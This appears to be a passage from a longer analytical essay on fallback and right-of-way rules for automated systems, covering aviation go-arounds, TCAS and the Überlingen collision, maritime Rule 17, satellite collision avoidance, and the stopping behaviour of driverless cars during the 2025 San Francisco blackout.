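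Whether the software will go around could still be hard to predict close to a limit. Suppose it goes around if the aircraft is more than 10 knots too fast at 300 feet. If an aircraft averages 8 knots too fast, and gusts vary its speed with a standard deviation of 4 knots, a single reading would trigger a go-around 31% of the time. A controller who knew the rule and the average speed could only guess the outcome. Averaging five independent readings would reduce the chance of a go-around to about 13%. Campbell and colleagues likewise suggest allowing for momentary deviations.

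Gusts also affect every arrival at the same airport. Ten aircraft running identical software might all go around within a few minutes and fly the same missed approach, and the controller would have to find room for all of them. An aircraft that abandons a landing still needs fuel, airspace and another runway slot, whereas a driverless car may be able to abandon its trip by stopping.

Automating the V1 rule would be harder still. Software that prevented crews from aborting above V1 would have stopped the captain at Columbia from doing so, but it would also have forced the MD-83 at Ypsilanti to keep accelerating when it couldn't leave the ground. The MD-83's elevator, the part of the tail that raises the nose, had jammed while the aircraft was parked in high winds, and the crew's normal check of the controls couldn't reveal the jam. To choose correctly in both cases, the software would have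 needed to detect a fault that nobody knew about until the aircraft failed to lift off.

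## Rules that assign who moves and who holds course

When a crew breaks off a landing, a controller can move other aircraft out of its way. If two aircraft are seconds from colliding, the controller may not have time to do this, and both crews may change course at once. They can then get in each other's way, like two people on a narrow pavement who keep stepping to the same side when either could easily get past if the other stood still.

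Suppose aircraft A and B are flying at the same height towards the same point:

| | B climbs | B descends |
|---|---|---|
| A climbs | They may collide | They pass safely |
| A descends | They pass safely | They may collide |

Whether a direction is safe depends on which one the other crew picks. If each crew picks at random, their choices clash half the time. If they try again after each clash, again picking at random, the chance of five clashes in a row is only 1 in 32. That is good enough for people on a pavement, but a crew might need ten seconds for each attempt, and two jets can close three or four kilometres in that time. Identical programs could do worse than people, because if both respond to a clash by reversing direction, they will keep clashing until they collide.

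A rule can settle the matter beforehand by having A climb and B descend. Suppose each crew keeps to its role with probability $c$ and otherwise does the opposite. They clash when exactly one of them departs from its role, which has probability

$$2c(1-c)$$

If two crews each independently follow their assigned roles 99% of the time, they clash about 2% of the time. At 90%, they clash 18% of the time, and at 50% the rule is no better than guessing. Even a crew that always follows its role isn't safe, because if the other crew does the opposite of what it was assigned, following the rule puts the first crew in the way.

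The rule could instead have one party move and the other hold its course. The moving party can then choose how to avoid a fixed path, but if it does nothing, nobody else acts.

### Rule 17 at sea

Ships use this second kind of rule. When two power-driven vessels are crossing and may collide, the international collision regulations require the one with the other on its starboard (right-hand) side to keep out of the way. Seafarers call it the give-way vessel and the other the stand-on vessel. The stand-on vessel's duties are in rule 17, which North of England P&I Association's *Rule 17* (2016) reproduces. They change as the ships get closer:

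1. The stand-on vessel must keep its course and speed.
2. It may manoeuvre once it becomes apparent that the give-way vessel isn't taking appropriate action.
3. It must do whatever will best help to avoid a collision once the give-way vessel can no longer prevent one alone.

Practical Boat Owner's *Stand-on vessel* explains that the first duty exists because a steady course makes the stand-on vessel easy to avoid, whereas the vessels could collide if both turned. It adds that the regulations don't give any vessel a right of way.

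Suppose two ships are crossing at right angles, each heading for the same point at 15 knots. When they are two nautical miles apart, they have 5.7 minutes before they collide. If the give-way ship needs two minutes to turn clear, the stand-on ship must act once they are 0.7 nautical miles apart. It may act earlier, once it is apparent that the give-way ship is not taking appropriate action. The rule sets no distance for this, because what is apparent depends on what the watchkeeper sees and how patient they are.

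An autonomous stand-on ship needs a test its software can apply to decide when to turn. If its designers choose one nautical mile, and the captain of a give-way ship habitually turns at 0.9, the two ships will start turning 17 seconds apart. Rule 17 has a safeguard for this. The US version for inland waters, in FindLaw's *Action by stand-on vessel (Rule 17)*, requires a power-driven stand-on vessel that acts early in a crossing to avoid turning to port for a vessel on its port side, if circumstances allow. The give-way ship will probably turn to starboard to pass behind, so a turn to port by the stand-on ship would take both into the same water. The give-way ship must still keep clear even after the stand-on ship has turned.

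The regulations also require a ship to sound at least five short blasts if it doubts that another is doing enough to avoid a collision. An autonomous ship could also publish the distance at which it will stop holding course, though another ship's captain who knew that distance might be tempted to wait for the software to turn first.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) planned to adopt a voluntary code for autonomous ships in May 2026 and to bring a binding one into force in 2032. In an earlier review of the existing treaties, it favoured keeping the collision regulations largely as they are. An autonomous ship would then have the same duties under rule 17 as any other ship, and its designers would have to specify a test for what counts as "apparent".

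### How TCAS coordinates two aircraft

Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works without help from the ground. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and works out whether any is on a collision course. The crew first hears a traffic advisory, which warns them to get ready. If the danger grows, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb" or "descend".

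If both aircraft have TCAS, their computers exchange their chosen directions over a data link so that the two instructions are opposite. If both computers choose the same direction at the same moment, the one with the higher transponder address reverses its choice, without any negotiation.

The pilots still have to fly the manoeuvre, and the standard assumption is that they react within five seconds and then accelerate vertically at 0.25 g. A level aircraft needs about three more seconds to reach the usual climb or descent rate of 1,500 feet per minute. Neither crew can see the other aircraft's instruction, so each has to trust that the other received the opposite one and is following it.

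### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft flying from Bergamo to Brussels collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people on the two aircraft died, 69 of them on the Tupolev. This account follows *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency.

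Both aircraft were at 36,000 feet, on paths that crossed at right angles. A single controller in Zurich was responsible for both. His colleague was resting, a practice managers had tolerated for years. Technicians working on the radar system had disabled the visual conflict warning on his screen and switched off the main telephone lines to neighbouring centres. The controller was also guiding a delayed Airbus to another airport from a second workstation on a different radio frequency, and a fault in the backup telephone kept him from calling that airport. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the conflict more than two minutes before the collision and tried to telephone him eleven times, but couldn't get through.

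| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | The controller begins an order to descend to 35,000 feet | |
| 36 | The crew starts down, and TCAS issues "climb" | TCAS issues "descend", and the captain starts down about two seconds later |
| 29 | The controller repeats the order | |
| 22 | | TCAS issues "increase descent" |
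| 13 | | The crew reports a TCAS descent, but the controller doesn't hear it |
| 8 | TCAS issues "increase climb" | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

TCAS had instructed the Boeing to descend because the Boeing was slightly lower than the Tupolev. A Tupolev pilot with no official duties on the flight pointed out that TCAS was ordering their aircraft to climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller's second message seemed to confirm this, although it placed the other aircraft on the wrong side. The controller then saw the Tupolev descending, considered the problem solved and turned back to the Airbus.

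Either plan would have worked if everyone had followed it:

| | Tupolev | Boeing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The controller's plan | Descends | Stays level | No collision |
| TCAS's plan | Climbs | Descends | Safe separation |
| What happened | Descends | Descends | Collision |

The controller gave his order too late to keep the required distance between the aircraft, but BFU concluded that the order would still have prevented the collision if TCAS hadn't reacted. Simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the first TCAS instructions would also have separated the aircraft safely if both crews had followed them accurately.

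The Tupolev crew had reasons to follow the controller instead of TCAS. Their operations manual described air traffic control as the most important means of avoiding collisions, but it prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS instruction. International rules let pilots use their own judgement and didn't clearly cover a conflict between TCAS and a controller. The crew had received TCAS training but had no suitable simulator to practise in. The BFU believed they would have followed TCAS if the controller hadn't spoken first.

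TCAS could reverse both instructions if a crew went the wrong way, but only under strict conditions. One was that the aircraft had already moved more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The aircraft were descending together, so they never met the conditions. Engineers had already developed a change to the software. In Eurocontrol's simulation, the changed software produced a reversal that would have separated the aircraft if the Boeing crew had obeyed it.

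In October 2002, the BFU recommended requiring pilots to follow TCAS whatever the controller had ordered, unless doing so was too dangerous. The International Civil Aviation Organization revised its procedures in 2003 to give TCAS priority over a controller's conflicting order. Pilots must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to a TCAS instruction, and controllers must not try to change an aircraft's path once its crew has reported such an instruction.

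That settled which plan prevails but didn't ensure that crews would follow it. In 2011, two aircraft near Bern came within 50 feet of each other vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally. According to a summary of the Swiss investigation that Squawk7777 (2013) copied to a pilots' forum, one crew followed TCAS at first, then obeyed the controller instead.

### How often pilots follow TCAS

*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), a study for Eurocontrol, measured how pilots responded to TCAS instructions. It used a year of radar data from the busiest part of Europe, covering more than nine million flight hours. The study examined 1,176 first instructions that lasted at least eight seconds and judged the responses to most of them in two ways.

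The simpler method checked whether the aircraft had reached the required vertical speed after eight seconds. Drozdowski and Michalski reported in *What's Going On Up There?* that only 38% of instructions counted as followed, and 58% as not followed or flown in the opposite direction. The international controllers' federation, IFATCA, repeated in *TCAS Needs Your Help!* that 34% of responses were in the opposite direction.

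That alarming figure is easy to misread. If an aircraft descending at 2,000 feet per minute receives an instruction to climb, a pilot who reacts after five seconds, as the standard assumes, will still be descending at about 550 feet per minute three seconds later. The second method allowed for reaction time and acceleration, and it counted a response as opposite only if the aircraft had changed its vertical speed in the wrong direction. By this measure, crews followed 55% of instructions, responded too weakly to 31% and too strongly to 4%, didn't respond to 9%, and went the wrong way in 1%.

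The difference matters most when both aircraft receive instructions. If crews respond independently, the chance that one follows its instruction and the other does the opposite is 2 × 0.38 × 0.34, or 26%, using the first method's figures, but only 2 × 0.55 × 0.01, or 1%, using the second's. Both aircraft received instructions in 172 encounters, and only one did in the other 84%. The first method therefore implies about 44 cases like Überlingen, and the second about two. The second estimate is much more plausible, although neither is exact because the rates come from all encounters, not just those in which both aircraft received instructions.

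Compliance also depended on the type of instruction TCAS gave. By the more lenient method, crews followed about two-thirds of instructions to level off but only about a third of those to climb or descend. Compliance was lowest among aircraft in level flight, as at Überlingen. Of 38 crews in level flight told to climb or descend, two had followed the instruction after eight seconds, 11 had responded weakly and 24 hadn't responded. The radar updated only every four seconds and estimated vertical speeds imperfectly, so some of those crews may have just begun to climb or descend.

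Following the instruction seemed to help. Among aircraft that came within a nautical mile of another after a single "descend" instruction, the five that followed it passed an average of 393 feet above or below the other aircraft, compared with 250 feet for the nine that didn't respond. The one that went the wrong way passed within 69 feet. The samples are small, and nobody knows how close the aircraft would have come without TCAS.

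An earlier Eurocontrol study of more than 800 flights, described by Fortune (2015), found that about 25% of pilots failed to take the correct action, and 36% failed to do so for follow-up instructions. Pilots follow TCAS far more often than they follow the rule to break off unstable approaches, but all the studies show that another crew can't safely assume full compliance. The studies used different data and definitions, so the differences between their figures don't show that pilots have become worse.

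### Letting the autopilot fly the manoeuvre

Airbus offers a function that links TCAS to the autopilot. 50SkyShades reports that the A380 and A350 can enter the right climb or descent without pilot action, and that Airbus added this partly because it feared pilots would react too slowly or wrongly. If the autopilot is off, the function shows the pilot what to fly. Airbus describes another function that makes TCAS issue fewer instructions in crowded airspace.

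Automation should remove most late and weak responses, which make up the largest group of failures on the lenient measure. It would help less when a crew has decided to obey someone else. The Tupolev pilots switched off the autopilot's altitude control to begin their descent just as TCAS issued "climb". A system like Airbus's would have shown them how to climb, but they would still have had to choose whether to follow the display or the controller.

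An autopilot also can't follow instructions that the aircraft never receives. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* reports that an average of 122 flights a day in core European airspace had TCAS out of service. If such a flight's transponder works, another aircraft's TCAS can still guide that aircraft around it, but the flight's own crew gets no matching instruction.

### Satellites that move and spacecraft that hold

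Satellites in low orbit travel at about 7.6 kilometres per second, too fast to dodge at the last second, but a tiny push made early enough will prevent a collision. If a satellite speeds up by one centimetre per second, its orbit rises slightly and takes longer to complete. After a day the satellite is about 2.6 kilometres behind where it would have been, and it reaches the point where the orbits cross about a third of a second late. But if the other craft makes the same push, it also arrives a third of a second late, and the two still collide.

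In 2021 NASA and SpaceX agreed who would move. SpaceX's Starlink satellites provide internet access and can avoid collisions automatically. Under NASA's *Nonreimbursable Space Act Agreement* with the company, Starlink satellites manoeuvre around NASA's spacecraft, and NASA keeps to its planned path unless SpaceX informs it otherwise. The process works roughly as follows:

1. NASA and SpaceX send the predicted paths of their spacecraft to a US military unit, and SpaceX updates its own at least three times a day.
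2. The unit checks the paths against each other, and SpaceX loads the resulting warnings onto its satellites.
3. A satellite's computer assesses the risk and moves the satellite if necessary.
4. If NASA needs to make a manoeuvre within 24 hours that nobody has checked, it contacts SpaceX and tries to give at least eight hours' notice.
5. If a satellite can no longer manoeuvre, SpaceX reports this as soon as practical, and NASA may have to move instead.

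A stand-on ship has to keep its course and speed, but a NASA spacecraft may change its orbit as long as the change is part of the path NASA has shared. Ground radar can't replace this sharing because it shows where a spacecraft is heading now, not its operator's plans. The agreement commits both sides only to "reasonable efforts" and creates no new legal claims, so it relies mainly on their shared interest in avoiding debris.

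According to the agreement, SpaceX aimed to have about 1,500 Starlink satellites in orbit by 2021. It has since launched many thousands more. It told US regulators that its satellites made about 144,000 avoidance manoeuvres in the six months to May 2025, or roughly 800 a day. Most of these probably didn't prevent a collision, because SpaceX moves its satellites at a much lower estimated risk than the 1 in 10,000 that many operators use. Each manoeuvre makes the last published path out of date, so a more cautious operator's satellites can be harder for others to plan around.

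An agreement between two operators does not bind a third. In December 2025 Michael Nicolls, a SpaceX vice-president, complained that a satellite from a Chinese launch had passed about 200 metres from a Starlink satellite, and that as far as SpaceX knew, nobody had coordinated the launch with other operators. The launch company, CAS Space, replied that it had chosen its launch time to avoid known objects, and that the close approach came nearly two days after the satellites separated from the rocket. No general rule required either satellite to move. Twenty operators would need 190 agreements to cover every pair, so a common rule like the one at sea would be much simpler.

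### When the other side fails to act

The main objection to holding course is that it can be fatal if the other party does nothing. This is true if the holding party may never move, but letting both parties move freely is also dangerous. An invented example compares three policies for the party assigned to hold course: never moving, moving early, and waiting before moving. Suppose the other party fails to act in 2% of encounters, and the two clash 10% of the time if both move at once. If the other party does nothing, an early manoeuvre by the holding party still leads to a collision 5% of the time, and a late one 20% of the time. In 1% of the encounters where the other party does act, a holding party that waits loses patience and moves just as the other begins to act.

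| Policy | Collisions per 1,000 encounters |
|---|---|
| Hold course whatever happens | 20 |
| Always move early | 99 |
| Hold course, then move if the other party hasn't | 5 |

With these numbers, holding course whatever happens is better than always moving if the other party fails less than about 9.5% of the time. Holding course first and then moving is better still, and it beats always moving until the other party fails about 40% of the time. Rule 17 follows this hold-then-move approach. Before 1972, the regulations required the stand-on vessel to hold course until the give-way vessel could no longer prevent a collision alone. The 1972 regulations allowed it to act earlier because waiting that long often left too little time.

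The late manoeuvre has to work with whatever the other party may belatedly do. At sea, the restriction on turning to port serves this purpose. In the air, a crew that stopped relying on the other aircraft and improvised could turn a safe pass into a collision, so a coordinated reversal by TCAS is a better remedy than the pilot's judgement. The Boeing captain at Überlingen kept to his role, and in the dark he had little chance of working out in 36 seconds that the Tupolev's crew had not kept to theirs.

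In orbit there is usually more time, but the holding party has to know that the other side has failed. In September 2019, before the NASA agreement, the European Space Agency moved its Aeolus satellite to avoid a Starlink satellite. SpaceX said a fault in its paging system had kept its staff from seeing messages about the rising risk. Under the NASA agreement, silence from SpaceX means its satellite will move, so a similar fault could leave both sides waiting. Cohen and Levesque's duty to notify doesn't help if the fault also blocks the notice. NASA can protect itself by checking whether the latest path from SpaceX avoids its spacecraft, and by setting a deadline after which it will move if no such path has arrived. It would have to tell SpaceX the deadline in advance, or both might move at once.

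## Stopping as the fallback of driverless cars

An aircraft that loses its control link needs a route to follow because it can't stop in mid-air. A driverless car usually can stop, and its designers rely on this as its fallback when it can no longer carry out its normal task. A car that halts at the kerb after a sensor fails can't run into anyone, but if it halts in a traffic lane, everyone behind it has to change their plans.

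### The minimal risk condition

SAE J3016, the standard that sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the end of a successful fallback. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) gives the standard's definition as a condition to which a person or the driving system may bring a vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when the vehicle can't or shouldn't complete its trip. *Minimal risk condition*, an entry in the vocabulary of the British standards body BSI, adds that the vehicle is stable and stopped.

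A level 4 system, such as a robotaxi, has to bring the car to a safe stop without a person's help anywhere it is designed to drive. A level 3 system can signal the person in the driver's seat to take over. According to the notes from J3016 in Connected Automated Driving's *Dynamic driving task fallback*, a level 3 car may stop itself when there is a clear shoulder beside it, but this isn't guaranteed everywhere.

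The standard sets no minimum for how safe the stopping place must be, although "minimal" suggests that the car has found the least dangerous one. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith writes that he has pressed for such a minimum for four years. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society published the article after the San Francisco power cut described below.

### In the lane or at the kerb

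When a driverless car can't keep driving, its software has to choose a way of stopping that the car can still carry out. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems — Minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) for automated driving* (2024) sorts these manoeuvres into types, and the two simplest are a straight stop and a stop within the lane. Pulling over is harder because the car has to find a space, steer towards it and detect any cyclists on the way.

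The right choice depends on the fault and the road. In an example from BSI, a car on a motorway with a minor sensor fault might move to the hard shoulder, brake gently and switch on its hazard lights. A slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) might halt immediately, because it can no longer properly detect what is ahead.

Let $q$ be the probability that pulling over causes a crash, $r$ the probability per minute that standing in the lane causes one, and $T$ the number of minutes until somebody moves the car. Pulling over is then safer when

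$$q < rT$$

With a damaged sensor, $q$ might be 1 in 10,000. Standing in the lane might cause a crash once in a million minutes on a quiet street, and once in 50,000 minutes on a motorway. If help takes 20 minutes, the risk of staying in the lane is 1 in 50,000 on the street and 1 in 2,500 on the motorway, so the car should stay in the lane on the street and pull over on the motorway. If a crew could reach the motorway in two minutes, the risk there would fall to 1 in 25,000, and the car should stay in the lane there too.

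The best manoeuvre therefore depends partly on how quickly the operator can send help, which the driver behind cannot know. The comparison also includes only crashes, so it leaves out the delay to an ambulance that has to wait those 20 minutes.

### Asking a person for advice

Often nothing is broken, but the car can't tell what it should do. Waymo's robotaxis contact a remote assistant in such cases. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the assistant advises the car on the safest action without taking over the controls, and the car typically then proceeds.

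Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026) reports about 70 assistants, split between the United States and the Philippines. Messages take 150 to 250 milliseconds on average, so any serious delay comes from waiting for a free assistant. Assistants can also give wrong advice. The National Transportation Safety Board reported that one told a car to drive past a school bus with its warning lights flashing.

Smith would call the system level 4 if the car keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits. He thinks level 3 is arguably the better label if the car pauses in a live lane where a human driver wouldn't. The distinction matters in practice because a level 3 car has its own person on standby, while hundreds of robotaxis may share a few dozen assistants.

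### What the UN rules require

UN Regulation 157, which entered into force in January 2021 (UN Treaty Collection, *United Nations Regulation No. 157*, 2020), covers cars that keep themselves in their lane while a driver stands by. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the car waits at least ten seconds, switches on its hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared. An amendment described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) raised the top speed to 130 km/h and added provisions on changing lanes and on minimal risk manoeuvres. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 360 metres during the ten seconds and another 160 while braking.

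A UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable safety risk, and must keep monitoring them on the road. The rules, which include UN Regulation 185, refer to a "mitigated" risk condition. AUTOCRYPT, which sells vehicle security software, explains in its summary *The UN GTR for ADS* that a car must bring itself to this condition if it needs a standby user and that user doesn't respond.

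The rules set out when a car must reach a minimal risk condition, but not how or where. Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* lists possible end states, from stopping in the lane to driving to the nearest parking spot. A car that stops in a live lane can therefore count as having reached the condition, although a separate provision covers unreasonable disruption of traffic.

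Regulators may also receive few reports of badly placed stops. SAE noted in April 2026 that manufacturers don't have to report a car that makes its fallback stop in an unsafe place, and that the regulation doesn't define an unsafe place (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, 2026). The working group listed remote assistance as a topic for later, so the new rules don't cover it, although it was the part of the system that failed in San Francisco.

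### The San Francisco outage

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. A car could also ask an assistant to confirm that it was safe to cross, and it would wait for the answer. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which oversees robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) gave this timeline:

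| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Noon | Some signals go dark, and the cars cross them without notable trouble |
| About 3 PM | Waymo starts returning cars to the depot because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 PM | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| About 5:55 PM | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up the parking and recall of its cars |
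| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still out |

Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that met the Commission's definition of a stoppage, meaning the car stood still for at least two minutes and couldn't proceed without outside help. Waymo pointed out that some of these had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. The filing doesn't include the stops' durations, but at the two-minute minimum they add up to 53 hours.

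Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days after the outage, had given the more flattering number of over 7,000 dark signals successfully crossed that day. But it also said that the outage caused "a concentrated spike" in requests. The resulting backlog delayed some answers and added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

These figures are compatible. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, which Waymo denies, there would have been at most 23 long stops for every 100 crossings. But the 7,000 crossings are a total for the whole day, including an afternoon when the cars coped well. They don't show how often Waymo's cars were getting stuck by half past five, which a bus driver approaching a junction at that time needed to know.

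The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) gave a harsher account in its summary of a public hearing held on 2 March 2026. It reported that at least three Waymo cars had hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars manually, which fits Waymo's figure of just under 4% of stops. SFCTA also stated that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it probably confused cars with stops, since Waymo had only 829 cars in the area.

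The surge also slowed the hotline that first responders use to reach Waymo. City officials complained that one response took almost an hour. According to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі замерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation, emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent nearly three hours on the line. Mayor Daniel Lurie told reporters that he had phoned Waymo's chief executive to ask that the cars leave the road immediately, and that the company complied.

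### How a queue of cars builds up

Imagine that 200 cars ask for help at the same moment, and that 20 assistants spend one minute on each request. They clear 20 requests a minute, so the last car gets its answer after

$$\frac{200}{20} \times 1 = 10 \text{ minutes}$$

The average wait is 5.5 minutes, and 180 of the 200 cars stand still for at least two minutes, which is long enough to count as a stoppage.

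A steady stream of requests can do more damage than a single burst. If 800 cars are on the road and each reaches a dark signal every four minutes while moving, they make 200 crossings a minute. If cars request confirmation at 5% of those crossings, ten requests arrive each minute and the assistants are idle half the time. At 10%, the assistants can just keep up if requests arrive evenly.

At 15%, 30 requests arrive each minute and the queue grows. Growth slows as more cars stop, because a waiting car makes no further requests. The queue levels off at about 270 cars, a third of the fleet, with each waiting about 13 minutes. Watching the cars at 5% would not have shown that tripling how often they ask could stop so much of the fleet.

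The real process can be worse, because stopped cars get in one another's way. Smith noticed in pictures of the outage that some robotaxis were blocking others. If five are lined up at a junction and the assistants answer the front car last, the four behind it stay stuck even after they have permission to go. Answering the front car first would free the lane sooner with no extra staff, but the software would have to treat the cars as parts of one system.

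### What went wrong

Waymo's account supports the explanation that its queue of requests from cars to their assistants was overloaded. Some experts first suspected that the blackout had cut the mobile network and left the cars unable to reach the assistants, but Waymo doesn't mention lost connections in its filing. Smith also considered a network failure, along with the possibility that the cars were rejecting the assistants' advice or that Waymo was handling the queue badly. Requests surged close to sunset, so failing light may have made the cars less certain, though Waymo doesn't mention this in its filing either.

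Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in driverless car safety, told Fortune that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo couldn't help so many cars at once. He thought it should have suspended service as soon as the cars started having trouble. According to Waymo's timeline, it did so about 55 minutes after the surge in requests.

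Koopman's judgement fits the evidence, although the software contributed. Waymo writes that it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment and was only now adapting them to its present scale. A rule that makes cars ask for help may be sensible with 50 cars but can block a city with 800. Waymo's managers were responsible for noticing that growth had changed the rule's effect.

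Waymo has since added an internal alert that warns staff when requests about dark signals rise suddenly. Staff can now also mark a region as blacked out. In ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), Waymo's Chinmay Jain explains that cars in such a region no longer need to contact an assistant at dark lights. At the hearing, the company also described more training for its hotline staff and a system for deciding which problems to handle first.

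Having the cars cross without asking an assistant removes a check meant to catch mistakes. If assistants would have corrected one crossing in 2,000, then 7,000 crossings without them would include three or four errors. That might still be better than hundreds of blocked junctions, but only Waymo can measure the real rate. At the hearing, its representatives declined to give the ratio of assistants to cars, how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic, or when the company would have more capacity. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the queue calculation with real numbers.

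### When pulling over does the harm

Pulling over, the obvious remedy for a car stuck in traffic, can go wrong, as a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 showed. A human-driven car struck a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked hard but hit her and stopped with her underneath.

The Cruise car's software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car was supposed to clear the lane after that kind of crash, so it pulled towards the kerb and dragged the woman about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars later that month, and the company recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would stay still after similar crashes.

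Waymo's cars stood still when they should have moved, and Cruise's car made the opposite mistake after a collision. Cruise could have programmed its cars never to move after a collision, but then a car with a scratched mirror would block a lane until someone came for it. Pulling over is safe only if the car interprets its surroundings correctly, and it often has to decide whether to pull over just after that interpretation has gone wrong. Stopping in the lane depends much less on interpreting the surroundings correctly.

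### Is a stop safe because it is simple?

This is the core of the case for stopping as a fallback:

1. A stationary car can't drive into anyone.
2. Stopping needs few working parts, so the car can still do it after most faults.
3. Engineers can test it more thoroughly than a complicated manoeuvre.
4. Other people can foresee it, because the car does much the same thing whatever the fault.
5. They can therefore plan around it.

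The first three premises are strong, and they are also the reasons for handing a drone over to a simple controller. The fourth is only half true, because people can foresee that a confused robotaxi will stop, but not when or where it will be confused. Knowing that it will stop is enough for a driver waiting behind it at a junction, but a driver coming round a bend at speed also needs to know where.

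If that driver is travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph), reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, stopping takes 120 metres. If the bend hides the stationary car until it is 80 metres away, the driver hits it at about 49 mph. On a city street at 25 mph, the same driver would need only 27 metres to stop. A stopping rule that works well for a robotaxi in town can therefore be dangerous on motorways.

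Passengers bear some of the risk when a driverless car stops. On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 Baidu robotaxis halted in Wuhan because of what police called a "system malfunction". The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) reports that some stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides, and that some passengers were afraid to get out. Police reported no injuries. A screen in one car showed a message that staff would probably arrive in five minutes. Nobody came, so the passenger pressed the emergency button and eventually left the car without help.

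Even a safe stop can block the way for emergency crews. One stopped car seldom matters much, since an ambulance can take another street. But if an ambulance has to pass ten junctions and stopped cars block 1% of all junctions at random, it gets through without meeting a blockage about 90% of the time. If they block 10%, that falls to about 35%. A hundred stops on the same evening are therefore much worse than a hundred spread over a year, and a shared cause makes them happen together, as with the drones in a strong wind.

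A stop may also not stay stable. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, crowds and closed roads trapped around a dozen Waymo cars in San Francisco. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) reports that some waited so long that their batteries ran down. They could then no longer drive away when the road cleared, and tow trucks had to remove cars.

### Stops that people cause on purpose

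The more reliably a driverless car stops, the easier it is for people to stop it deliberately. In the summer of 2023, activists in San Francisco found that a traffic cone on the bonnet would disable a Cruise or Waymo car, and they encouraged others to try it. In 2024, a passenger in the city filmed men who stood in front of her Waymo and asked for her phone number while the car waited. The men could block the car because they knew it wouldn't run them over, whereas a human driver might have reversed or edged forward.

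People who want to block a driverless car can rely on it to stop, but making it less likely to stop would endanger pedestrians who step out by mistake. After the car stops, the operator can have an assistant speak to the people outside, find a way round them or call the police. This keeps assistants busy, so a group that stopped many cars at once could create the same queue for assistants as a blackout.

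Police can also put the same knowledge to good use. According to GSMinfo, officers in Austin have learned to knock on the window of an empty robotaxi to make it call for support. The draft guidance to the new UN rules goes further. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, the car needs a strategy for recognising and obeying instructions from officials, such as "pull over" or "move out of the way". The manufacturer may meet this requirement through remote help or by letting the official drive.

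### Limits, reserves and early suspension

A regulator could limit fleet size. The European Union has let manufacturers register fully automated vehicles since 2022, but no more than 1,500 of one type a year, according to EUR-Lex, its database of laws. That cap wouldn't have prevented the trouble in San Francisco, which involved only 829 cars. A more useful limit would tie the number of cars in a city to the number of people who can help them. In the queue example, 20 assistants can keep up with 800 cars if the cars request help at 10% of dark signals, but with only about 530 if they request it at 15%.

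The operator could instead keep staff in reserve. To support all 800 cars at 15%, it would need 30 assistants, or 50% more. Covering a sudden burst would be far more expensive, because answering 200 simultaneous requests within two minutes takes 100 assistants, most of whom would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. Reserves on call at home would arrive too late for the first cars. Reserve assistants suit a problem that builds up over an hour, but for a burst it is better to have cars that don't all need to request help.

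Suspending service early keeps the backlog of requests small, but someone has to recognise the problem in time. If requests exceed answers by ten a minute and a manager stops sending cars into the area after five minutes, about 50 requests will be waiting, which 20 assistants can answer in two and a half minutes. After an hour there may be hundreds. Suspension doesn't clear the streets immediately, because cars still have to cross dark junctions to reach a depot or a parking space. It also strands people who had planned to use the service, perhaps because the trains weren't running either.

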